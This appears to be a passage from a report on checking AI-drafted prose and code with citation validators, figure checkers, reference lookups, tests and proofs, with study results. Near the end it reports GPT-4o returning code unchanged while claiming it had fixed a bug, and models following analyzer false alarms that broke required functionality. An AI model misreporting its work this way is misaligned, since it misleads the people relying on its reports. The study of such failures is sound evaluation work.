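Guan also tried adding the citations after composition, with the other steps unchanged. Citation precision fell only from 84 to 79 percent, but 11 percent of sentences had no citation. So the main benefit of taking the quotation first is that every sentence has a passage to check. Three graduate students, who did not know which system had written each claim, took an average of 9 seconds to check a claim against its quoted passages and 31 seconds against the longer passages cited in the one-step drafts. They judged 89 percent of the claims from Guan's system fully supported, compared with 68 percent from the one-step drafts. Guan's system costs about eight times as much to run, which is easily worth it if people are going to check the claims. These results come from English-language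 news, so they may not carry over to documents full of tables.

### Testing whether the passage alone gives the answer

Lin and colleagues propose a stricter test than matching words. They ask the model the original question again, giving it only the cited passage instead of the whole document. If the model gives the same or an equivalent answer, the passage is "verifiable provenance". A passage is minimal if removing any one sentence would change the answer. The team works with journalists who are building a database of police use-of-force records, which run to more than 1.5 million pages. A short passage that contains an officer's name saves the journalists from reading dozens of pages to confirm it.

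The researchers numbered the sentences in each document and asked three models which ones supported a given answer. The sentences that GPT-4o chose reproduced the answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4o mini and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper says that the models' choices fail this test roughly half the time, but that is true only of Gemini 2 Flash. The average failure rate across the three models is about 36 percent. All three are old models, and newer ones may do better.

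Lin and colleagues also wrote a program, BLIP, that finds a passage from which the model can give its original answer. One of its strategies is to add blocks of text, most relevant first, until the model gives that answer, and then remove sentences for as long as the answer stays the same. Running the program costs about as much as asking the original question.

An answer can pass the test and still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake with the passage as it did with the full document. The question also has to be precise, since "the revenue of Amazon" could mean a quarter's revenue or a year's. If the question asks for a calculated result, such as the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, a passage containing only the number 3 would pass, although nobody could check the average from it. A model that learned the answer in training could also pass with a passage that doesn't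 contain it, so the test is most useful for facts that can't have been in its training data.

### Accurate quotations that support only part of the claim

Zhang and colleagues' clinical study, from September 2026, measures how often an accurate quotation does not fully support its claim. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 sections of the four guidelines. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the relevant sections once, and 14 models answered from that selection. The 14 models had to write two or three sentences and attach a short, word-for-word quotation to each claim.

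A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and small differences in formatting. A checking model then used only the question, the sentence and the quotations to judge whether the quotations supported every point in the sentence. Two of the researchers labeled 70 examples by hand, and their labels matched the checking model's on 91 and 89 percent of them.

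Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0 percent of its 658 claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of the claims. In two repeat runs, the quotations fully supported 43.4 and 43.2 percent. Nearly all the other quotations supported part of their claims. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week.

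The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds claims whose missing support the checking model found elsewhere in the supplied sections.

| | Accurate quotation | Full support | Full support, revised prompt | Full support, including text the model did not quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
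| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 45.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the unsupported details therefore came from the guidelines, but Opus 5 had failed to quote the passages containing them. This was partly due to the original prompt, which specified a "SHORT" passage. With a revised prompt that required a passage supporting every point in the claim, Opus 5's rate rose by 17 points. Long sentences also contributed. More than half of Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, and the quotations fully supported 28 percent of those, compared with 59 percent of claims under 25 words. GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 at every length, so long sentences explain only part of the difference between them.

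The exact rates depend on which model judges the claims. The main checking model found full support for 37.8 percent of the claims to which Opus 5 had attached an accurate quotation, while Grok 4.3 found full support for 29.6 percent of them. The study's conditions were also close to ideal, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

In Guan's sample, 90 percent of quotations supported their claims, a far higher share than Opus 5 reached with either prompt. The two studies used different texts and standards, so the gap could have several causes. A likely one is that Guan's model wrote one small claim for each quotation, while Opus 5 often put a drug, a dose, a date and a reason into one sentence and then quoted only a fragment of the source. A drafting prompt should therefore ask for single claims, each with a quotation long enough to cover every detail.

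### One claim from the brief

Suppose the brief will include this sentence: "Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose 80 percent in fiscal 2026, while its revenue rose 18 percent." A script calculates both percentages from four figures (spending and revenue for 2026 and 2025), so the model extracts four claims. One is that Microsoft spent $115,948 million on property and equipment in the year ended June 30, 2026.

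If the model quotes only "115,948", the program will find it in the filing, but the quotation doesn't support the claim because it doesn't identify the item, the year or the unit. Quoting the whole row adds the item's name and the figures for 2025 and 2024. Because the row includes the 2024 figure, the model could also quote it to support the false claim that Microsoft spent $44.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and the program would still find a match.

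Lin and colleagues' test might not be conclusive. A model given only the row has to guess the order of the years, and if it guesses that the newest comes first, it gives the right answer by luck.

The record needs to include the title of the statement, the words "in millions", the column headings and the row. These are in different places on the page, so the record should hold them as several short quotations, which the program finds separately. If the quotations are true, the claim about $115,948 million must be true and the one about $44.5 billion must be false.

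The program should require an exact match for figures. If the model copied 115,948 as 115,984, the row would still pass Guan's 85 percent threshold for an approximate match. But with an exact rule, if the model writes "$115.9 billion" in its quotation, the program will find no match and drop a true claim. The script then can't calculate Microsoft's 80 percent growth rate, which will be missing from the brief unless someone reads the list of dropped claims and copies 115,948 from the filing.

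Once all four claims are tied to their passages, the model writes the sentence and labels it with the claims it used. A reviewer can then check the sentence by reading four figures under their headings and repeating two divisions.

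## Checking citations, quotations, figures and formats by program

A program can check every claim in a draft within seconds and apply the same rule to each, but the rule always tests something narrower than whether the claim is true. For example, a validator that requires a four-digit year will accept 2024 where the draft should have 2025. Anyone deciding how much still needs to be read after the programs have run needs to know what a pass on each check proves.

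### Format

The simplest validators check the format of the model's output without using the sources. Drafting software often asks the model for its claims in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The software also supplies a schema, which lists the required fields and the kind of value each may hold. For the investment brief, the schema might require a company, a line item, a fiscal year, an amount in millions of dollars and a page number. A validator then rejects any record that lacks a page number or has "about 90 billion" where a number should be. If a record passes, other software can read it and no required field is blank.

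Some useful rules compare one field with another, such as requiring the stated number of claims to equal the number listed. Verma (*Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, 2026) points out that the standard schema language cannot express such rules, so a program has to apply them after the model has finished.

When a record fails, the software usually sends the error message back to the model and asks it to try again. Verma ran 973 three-step jobs this way on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, with up to three retries per step. About 76 percent of first attempts passed, and 948 jobs finished. The most common failure was a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in a chat window. Only 48 percent of the fenced outputs passed after Verma deleted the backticks. Nearly all the rest contained text over a length limit, a problem missing from the original error message. Claude Haiku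 4.5 produced 640 of the 681 fenced outputs, so the 48 percent mostly describes one model. Verma recommends removing the fence and validating again before composing the error message, which takes little extra work, but did not test whether this reduces retries.

Format rules also reject acceptable answers. One schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, so the validator rejected "888_7th_avenue", a GPT-5.6 model's faithful answer for something whose name was a street address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times because its text exceeded a limit of 250 or 400 characters, never by more than 100. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against higher limits, all 18 passed. A high rejection rate may therefore mean that the rule needs changing.

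### Constrained decoding

Software can also prevent format errors while the model is writing. A model normally picks each piece of text from its whole vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a program works out which pieces could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and has the model pick from what remains. If the schema requires a four-digit year and the output so far ends with the field name "year" and a colon, the model can pick only pieces made of digits. After the fourth digit, it can write only a comma or a closing bracket.

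The program converts the schema into a set of states beforehand so that it can keep track of its place. Each state lists what may come next and which state follows. For nested data, the program must also remember which brackets are still open. According to Verma, implementations vary in their support for the finer features of schemas, so a validator should still run afterwards.

Requiring a model's output to fit a schema controls the form of the answer, but it can also affect the content. If the schema allows only "USD" or "EUR" as a currency and the source gives an amount in yen, the model has to choose one of two wrong answers. Adding a "not found" option lets it avoid both.

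*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often well-formed output contains wrong values. It gave 21 models 5,000 questions, each with Wikipedia passages and a schema, and compared every value in the replies with an answer key. The median model followed the schema in 97.5 percent of its replies. The paper says that models above 97 percent still got 17 to 31 percent of their values wrong, but the range in its own results is 17 to 25 percent. The 31 percent belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the schema in only 85.8 percent of its replies. GPT-5.4 followed it in 99.97 percent of its replies and got 17.5 percent of its values wrong.

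The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. A value counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly, so "United States" is marked wrong where the key has "American", and a correct list is marked wrong if its order differs. One sample record has a field for a written explanation, which two correct answers would rarely word identically. Giving partial credit for shared words raises GPT-5.4's score from 82.5 to 88.7 percent. But some errors are real, such as one model recording the target age as "25 to 35" for a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35. On long meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7 percent of values exactly right.

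When Singh and colleagues turned on constrained decoding for three models working from the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema less often with enforcement than without it.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found larger effects in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The study tested three models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. The table gives percentages of all outputs.

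| | Schema only requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Valid format and right answer | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid format and wrong answer | 49.5 | 88.9 |

The share of usable answers barely changed. A validator could have rejected 38.5 percent of the outputs before and none afterwards, because the format errors had become well-formed wrong answers.

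In another of Ray's tests, enforcing the format made the answers much worse. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format, whether the prompt merely asked for it or the software enforced it, but 91.5 percent of entries were correct without enforcement and 48.0 percent with it. Almost all the failures were wrong durations. For example, one entry listed 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and a calendar program would have booked it.

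These results don't justify avoiding schemas. One of the three small models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement, and without it more than half of its outputs had an invalid format. Ray tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters, and the larger models in Singh and colleagues' test barely changed. Ray's remedy is to let the model work out the answer in ordinary text and convert it to the schema afterwards. In a smaller trial with four models, 40.7 percent of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8 percent when the models wrote straight into the schema.

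### Whether the cited source exists

If a draft may cite only supplied files, a program needs only a list of those files to check the references. References to the open web are harder to check, because a page the program can't find may once have existed.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell dead links from made-up ones. Their program requests each cited page. If the page does not open but the archive has a copy, the link probably led to a real page that has since gone. If the archive has no copy, the model probably made up the address. Across ten models and research agents from 2025, 5 to 18 percent of links did not open, and 3 to 13 percent had no archived copy either. Rao and colleagues call the second range a lower bound,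 but it could also be too high, since the archive has never saved some real pages.

Checking dead links against the archive makes a large difference for some systems. About 10 percent of the links from OpenAI's deep-research agent were dead, but two-thirds of those had archived copies. A validator that rejected every dead link would have rejected mostly real sources.

Rao and colleagues then let models run the check themselves and replace bad links. Broken links fell from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. Between 10 and 20 percent of links stayed undecided, often because a site blocks automated requests or charges for access. When the researchers opened 600 undecided links in an automated browser, 89 percent led to an existing page. An undecided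 link should therefore go to a person instead of being deleted.

Other tools look up titles and authors. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, has one that searches the web and academic databases for each cited paper. Fortune (2026) reported that the company used it to find invented references in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero says the tool is more than 99 percent accurate, but accuracy is a poor measure of a check for rare errors. If one reference in a hundred is invented, a tool that accepts every reference is 99 percent accurate even though it catches none of the invented ones.

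### What a lookup would have caught in published reports

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and then withdrew it. According to Scroll.in, at least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography did not exist. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, thought someone had most likely included AI-generated references without checking them. A program can look up 67 titles in a few minutes, and this check should have flagged all six. It would not have shown whether the other sources supported the claims the policy cited them for.

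A lookup can leave many citations still to be checked, as it would for *Total Experience*, the consulting firm KPMG's October 2025 report on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026) found that five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source, 28 resembled a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to identify. KPMG has since removed the report from its websites. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used or how much of the report the system wrote.

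A lookup that required the right title and author would have flagged about 40 of the 45 citations, easily enough to stop publication. But suppose an editor had responded by correcting the references. GPTZero also judged whether the likely source supported the claim, and its verdicts add up as follows:

| | Supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 accurate citations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
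| 28 altered citations | 11 | 5 | 12 |

With corrected references, all 33 citations would have passed a lookup, but 21 would still have lacked full support. One accurate citation is to an article about the Swiss bank UBS that doesn't describe AI agents. Another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, uses "agents" to mean human employees. A program that searched the source for that keyword would have passed the citation.

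GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and it did not check every claim in the report. However, four of its verdicts have outside support. Transport for London, UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service disputed KPMG's account of how they use AI in comments to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero had put the citations for all four in the "does not support" group.

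### Matching quotations

A quotation validator searches the source file for the words the model gives as quotations, as in the quotation-first drafting described earlier. An exact match proves that the file contains those words in that order. But the words may be about a different company from the one in the claim, or come from a sentence describing an opinion that the source rejects. Even a relevant quotation may support only part of its claim, as most of Claude Opus 5's quotations did in Zhang and colleagues' clinical study.

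Exact matching also rejects good quotations when a PDF splits a word across two lines or uses a different kind of apostrophe. Approximate matching tolerates such differences. A common method counts the fewest single-character changes that turn the quotation into the source text, then divides by the length. But a few characters can reverse the meaning. Take the invented sentence "The company does not expect capital spending to fall in 2026", which has 60 characters. A quotation that drops "not" and the space after it differs by four characters, so it is a 93 percent match and would pass the 85 percent threshold in Guan's system.

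A safer rule ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitalization but requires every word and digit to match. Some quotations from badly scanned documents will fail this check, and a person can compare those with the page image.

### Matching figures to the right source

The simplest check on a figure is to search the sources for the number. *Beyond fabrication*, published in October 2026, tested this on scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, using the agents' result files as the sources. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of numbers by hand, and 211 of these were reported results. They traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 were missing from the files. A search for the number alone would therefore miss 47 of the 53 errors. For example, one paper gave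 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations, but the matching entry was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

The researchers wrote a checker that also tests whether the number comes from the right place. It uses no language model and works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper. An entry of 0.0804 matches "8.04%".
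2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching entry. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(*c* × *u*), where *c* is the number of distinct words around the claim and *u* is the number of distinct words in the claim and the entry together. The best entry has to score at least 0.12.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. To make them, it changes the last digit by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in each direction, so the decoys for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than every decoy.

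In one paper, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" gives a value of 0.8749 bits. The best match is an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a configuration setting that scores only 0.11, so the checker does not certify the number. The people who labeled the numbers agreed with the checker in both cases.

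The decoys protect against coincidental matches. If a results file has thousands of similar entries with similar labels, an invented number may match one of them by chance. The researchers tried the checker on values they knew to be false. It certified 18.9 percent of them with the word score alone and 1.3 percent with the decoy test. On the hand-labeled numbers, however, the decoy test did not improve precision, and the count of correctly certified numbers fell from 95 to 78. Few of those numbers were missing from the files, so there were few for the test to reject. The test is more useful for a draft whose author may have made numbers up than for one with numbers copied from the wrong row.

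The researchers compared several rules on 129 numbers that they had not used to tune any of the methods. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Correctly accepted | Share of the 94 traceable numbers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100 |
| A checking model (Claude Opus 5.5) accepts it | 102 | 91 | 97 |
| The checker certifies it | 57 | 51 | 54 |
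| Both the checker and the model accept it | 52 | 51 | 54 |

The combined rule, which adds the model to the checker, cut the checker's errors from six to one without losing any correct numbers. But it certified only about half of the traceable numbers, and someone still has to look at the rest. Most of the numbers that the checker left uncertified were traceable, and it often missed them because several figures in one sentence had diluted the word score. A program that deleted every uncertified number would therefore do more harm than good.

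All of this comes from one collection of papers, and members of the research team labeled the numbers. The checker skips whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it would need changes to handle company accounts in millions of dollars.

### Recalculating results

A program can recalculate a percentage, total or average from its inputs and compare the answer with the draft. Such checks are older than language models. Statcheck, a program used in psychology, recalculates p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. When researchers ran it on some 250,000 p-values, about one paper in two contained a p-value that didn't match its recalculation, according to *Beyond fabrication*. The GRIM test looks for averages that cannot occur. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47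 is impossible.

A pass proves that the chosen formula gives this result from the inputs. The inputs or the formula may still be wrong. The formula is wrong, for example, if it gives a change in percent when the draft should have given it in percentage points.

The results also have to agree across the document. EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty programs in May 2026, partly because of invented references. According to AB magazine, the report's summary put the loyalty-points market at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50 percent of it, or $60 billion to $100 billion, unused. The multiplication is correct, but later pages put the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. If each figure had carried a label for what it measured, a program could have found the contradiction by comparing all the figures labeled "unused points". Somebody would still have had to check the source, because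 both figures could be wrong.

### Linters for prose

A prose linter can flag a repeated word, two spellings of one name, a dollar amount with no year in the same sentence, or a leftover placeholder like "insert figure here". It runs as fast as a format check, but good rules are harder to write because ordinary language has many legitimate exceptions. A pass shows only that the text contains none of the patterns in the rules. The linter doesn't check the text against its sources, so it would pass both "Amazon spent $83 billion in 2025" and "Amazon spent $132 billion in 2025".

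A linter can also flag sentences for a reviewer to check. For the investment brief, it could mark words such as "mostly", "because", "all" and "nearly", which often introduce an unsupported detail or an exaggeration. Many of the flagged sentences will be fine, so these rules should add a note for the reviewer instead of blocking the draft.

### Three figures from the brief

Suppose the draft contains these statements:

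- Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in fiscal 2026.
- Alphabet's revenue rose 13 percent in 2025.
- Amazon spent $83.0 billion on property and equipment in 2025.

The Microsoft figure is right. Alphabet's revenue rose 15 percent, but the draft gives a different figure because it divided the increase of $52,818 million by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue. Amazon's $83.0 billion comes from the correct row of the correct filing, but it is the amount for 2024.

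Each statement comes with a page number and the relevant row, copied word for word. The table assumes that the programs can convert millions to billions and that every figure in the filings is labeled with its company, row and year.

| Check | Microsoft, $115.9 billion | Alphabet, 13 percent | Amazon, $83.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | pass | pass | pass |
| Filing is on the source list | pass | pass | pass |
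| Quoted row is in the filing | pass | pass | pass |
| Number appears in the filing | pass | uncertain | pass |
| Word score and decoys | pass | uncertain | pass |
| Recalculation | not needed | **fail** | not needed |
| Prose linter | pass | pass | pass |
| Lookup by company, row and year | pass | pass for both inputs | **fail** |

The results for Alphabet's 13 percent are uncertain because the filing contains many percentages, and one of them may match by chance. Recalculating the percentage shows whether it is correct.

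Amazon's figure passes every check but the last, including the word score, which counts the year as just one word among several. If the words around the claim are "Amazon", "purchases", "property", "equipment" and "2025", and the labels on the entry are the same except for "2024", they share four of six distinct words. The score is 4 ÷ √(5 × 6), or 0.73, far above the threshold of 0.12, and no decoy value appears in that row. If the draft also said that the spending was 11.6 percent of Amazon's revenue, that claim would pass recalculation too, since 82,999 divided by the 2025 revenue of 716,924 is 11.6 percent.

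The last check catches the error because it starts from the labels in the claim (Amazon, purchases of property and equipment, 2025) instead of searching for a place where the number occurs. The program finds the one cell those labels identify, which contains 131,819, and rejects the claim because that does not match 82,999.

*Beyond fabrication* recommends inserting numbers into the text directly from the result files, so that the model never retypes them. For the brief, the model would write a sentence with a slot for Amazon's 2025 purchases, and the program would fill it. If someone attached the wrong year to a column when preparing the filing, the program would insert the wrong figure and the lookup would confirm it. So a person should compare the column headings with the original filing once, before drafting begins.

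## Checking drafted code with linters, tests and proofs

Programs can check code in more ways than they can check prose, because code follows a strict grammar and a computer can run it. The weakest checks show only that the code is well formed, while the strongest prove that it follows a stated rule for every allowed input. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and code can pass every check without doing what the user wanted.

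### One function and seven checks

Suppose a model drafts a Python function that splits a bill among *n* people. The function works in whole cents, so a bill of 100.00 is 10,000:

```python
def split_bill(total: int, n: int) -> list[int]:
    return [total // n] * n
```

The first line declares that the function takes two whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. In the second line, `//` divides and drops any remainder, and `* n` repeats the share *n* times. With four people, the function returns four shares of 25.00. With three, it returns three shares of 33.33, which add up to 99.99 and leave the restaurant a cent short.

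| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | the code follows the grammar of the language | pass |
| Type checker | each value is of the declared kind | pass |
| Linter | the code contains none of the listed patterns | pass |
| Static analyzer | the analyzer found none of the faults it looks for | pass, perhaps with a warning about *n* = 0 |
| Test with *n* = 4 | the answer is right for that input | pass |
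| Property test: the shares add up to the bill | the rule held for every input tried | **fail** |
| Formal proof of the same rule | the rule holds for every input the proof allows | no valid proof exists |

A compiler translates code into a form the machine can run, and stops if the translation fails. In languages such as C, it also stops when the code uses an undeclared name. A type checker would reject a call that passed the word "three" as *n*. But 33.33 and 33.34 have the same type, so it can't detect a wrong share.

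Like a simple linter, a static analyzer checks code without running it, but only the analyzer can follow a value from line to line and warn that *n* might be zero when the function divides by it. Many products combine linting and static analysis.

A property test replaces the single example with a rule and generates inputs at random. If *n* ranges from 1 to 20 and the bill can be almost any amount, the bill divides evenly only about 18 percent of the time, so the chance that ten random inputs would all pass is less than one in ten million. After finding a failure, property-testing tools usually look for a simpler one, such as a bill of one cent split between two people, where both shares are zero.

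The repaired function hands out the leftover cents one at a time:

```python
def split_bill(total: int, n: int) -> list[int]:
    share, left = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (n - left)
```

A function that splits a bill of 100.00 among three people returns 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33. A property test can show that the shares add up to the bill for the inputs it tried, but a proof covers every valid input. Let *n* be the number of people, *s* the share in cents, rounded down, and *r* the number of leftover cents. Then *r* people pay *s* + 1 and the other *n* − *r* people pay *s*, for a total of *r*(*s* + 1) + (*n* − *r*)*s* = *ns* + *r*, which is the bill by the definition of division with a remainder. The proof assumes that *n* is at least 1. Proofs about real software are far longer, so people write them in a formal language and check every step with a program called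 a proof checker.

The rule can be too weak. A function that charges the first person 100.00 and everybody else nothing also satisfies it, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. A second rule, that no two shares may differ by more than a cent, excludes this function, but neither rule determines who pays the extra cent.

### Sending error messages back to the model

As with format errors, the drafting software can send the message from a failed check back to the model and ask for a fix, until the code passes or the attempts run out. An analyzer's message gives the line and the rule it breaks, a failed test gives the input with the expected and actual results, and a proof checker shows which step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that made-up steps do little harm in proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

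Specific feedback seems to work better than general feedback. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, describes EffiLearner, a tool that asks models to make their code faster. When an older model, CodeLlama-70B, received only the total time and memory used, its revised code took 51.9 percent longer to run. When it received measurements for each line, the code took 9.6 percent less time.

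Repairs can also break working code. In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,061 short programs that passed their tests but had linter alerts, about 13 per program, and asked models to clear the alerts without changing what the programs did. Two-thirds of the alerts concerned style. Among the programs that still worked after editing, GPT-5.4 mini reduced alerts by a net 90.4 percent, but only 68.3 percent of the programs it edited still passed their tests.

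The models in that experiment had one attempt and couldn't run the tests. A loop can limit the damage with a test gate, which keeps a revision only if the tests still pass. Blyth and colleagues designed one such loop, described in Kadam's review, that sent GPT-4o a few alerts per round. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with security alerts fell from 45 to 13 percent, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37 to 47 percent.

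### Repair loops compared with choosing among several drafts

The review covers 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 measured any kind of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. For nearly three in ten of the results that showed a gain, the studies did not report whether the code still worked. Studies also often compare loops, which call the model several times, with a single answer.

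Kadam therefore reran ten techniques on four models, with the same number of model calls for each. One of the simplest is best-of-four. The model writes four drafts, and a program discards those that fail the example tests in the task and keeps the one with the fewest analyzer alerts. The analyzer loop instead starts from one draft and spends the other three calls on repairs, with a test gate. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5, with each security measure taken on a different benchmark:

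| | One draft | Best of four | Analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| Programs with a security alert (%) | 42.7 | 31.2 | 13.8 |
| Programs that work and withstand attacks (%) | 58.5 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Correct on HumanEval+, an older benchmark (%) | 96.4 | 98.1 | 90.2 |
| Correct on recent contest problems (%) | 69.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |

The loop cut security alerts by two-thirds, but the share of programs that worked and withstood attacks rose by only three percentage points. On HumanEval+ the loop made the code less correct, despite its test gate. The gate used only the examples in the task, while the scores come from hidden tests, so a repair could pass the gate and still break a case that the examples didn't cover.

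Kadam attributes much of this loss to HumanEval+, which the models have probably seen in training. On contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. But the loss may not be confined to HumanEval+. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in whole code bases, the analyzer loop scored lower than a single attempt for 11 of 13 models. Many of those gaps are small, but Opus 5.5 scored 8.9 points lower with the loop.

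With one call each, an instruction to write maintainable code increased the number of maintainability issues on all four models. Of 66 published techniques compared on Google's Gemma 4 31B, only one beat choosing among several drafts on the technique's own target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about one such result. A good starting workflow is probably to generate several drafts, test them all and keep the one with the fewest alerts.

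### Alerts while the model is still writing

Most loops check code only once the program is finished. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the analyzer Semgrep after every line the model wrote. With the method they call Steering, when Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and some advice to the prompt. The model continues from there. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the advice only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

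Steering worked best with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because their solutions tend to trigger alerts. A checking model judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

| Share of programs (%) | No guidance | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 96.3 | 82.2 |
| Secure | 54.3 | 77.6 |
| Works and is secure | 52.5 | 64.4 |
| Works and has no alerts | 10.0 | 57.1 |

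The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose by 47 points, but the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12. Judging the method by the analyzers' own alerts would therefore make it look about four times as effective as it was. The security verdicts are approximate, since two experts who labeled the same 50 programs agreed on only 66 percent of them. The checking model agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

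Steering produced 1.7 times as much text as unguided drafting. A loop in which the model criticized its own code without an analyzer did almost as well, at 63.5 percent, but produced 18.3 times as much text. Steering did not significantly improve the results of two older Qwen models on any of the three benchmarks, and these models often broke programs when a fix required restructuring the code.

Analyzers can miss most insecure programs. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests, 62 to 87 percent of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model. The analyzers flagged at most 5.6 percent of those insecure programs.

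False alarms did more damage. Tasks in a third benchmark, BaxBench, required a server to accept connections from outside its isolated environment. Semgrep flags that setting because it can expose a server to attackers. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases where the unguided program had worked, even though the prompt gave priority to the task, so outside programs couldn't reach the server. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves the code intact. In an automated loop, someone has to switch off the rules that conflict with the specification before drafting starts.

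### Tests too weak for the specification

Developers run a project's tests mainly to find out whether a change has broken anything, and those tests may not cover the change itself. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects. Most were bug fixes, typically four lines long. GPT-4o and two small models received the old file and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt each. The researchers compiled the resulting code and ran a static analyzer and the projects' tests on it. Two doctoral students then compared every patch with the human solution and traced how the patch handled inputs that had triggered the bug.

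One of the projects was FFmpeg, a program for processing audio and video. The researchers could run its test suite on 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all 56 passed. But the students judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong. Eight of the 75 changed nothing, so they could not make a passing test fail. In another project, GPT-4o returned three functions unchanged but wrote that it had fixed the bug.

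Across all the projects, GPT-4o's code passed 124 of 143 test runs, while the students accepted 69 of 212 patches. A current agent, which can run the code and try again, would probably fix many more of these bugs. But passing the same test suites would be no better evidence of a fix than it was for GPT-4o's code. The remedy is to require at least one test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

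The SWE-bench benchmarks include tests of this kind, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, but even these may cover only part of a fix. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each SWE-Bench Pro task that an automated filter had flagged. They judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken. In 9.4 percent of all tasks, the fault that reviewers of the task chose most often was that its tests checked too little of the requested feature. Other tests were too strict and rejected working code over details that weren't in the task description, so a failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

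Tests of a program's intended behavior also rarely cover attacks. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real code bases, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

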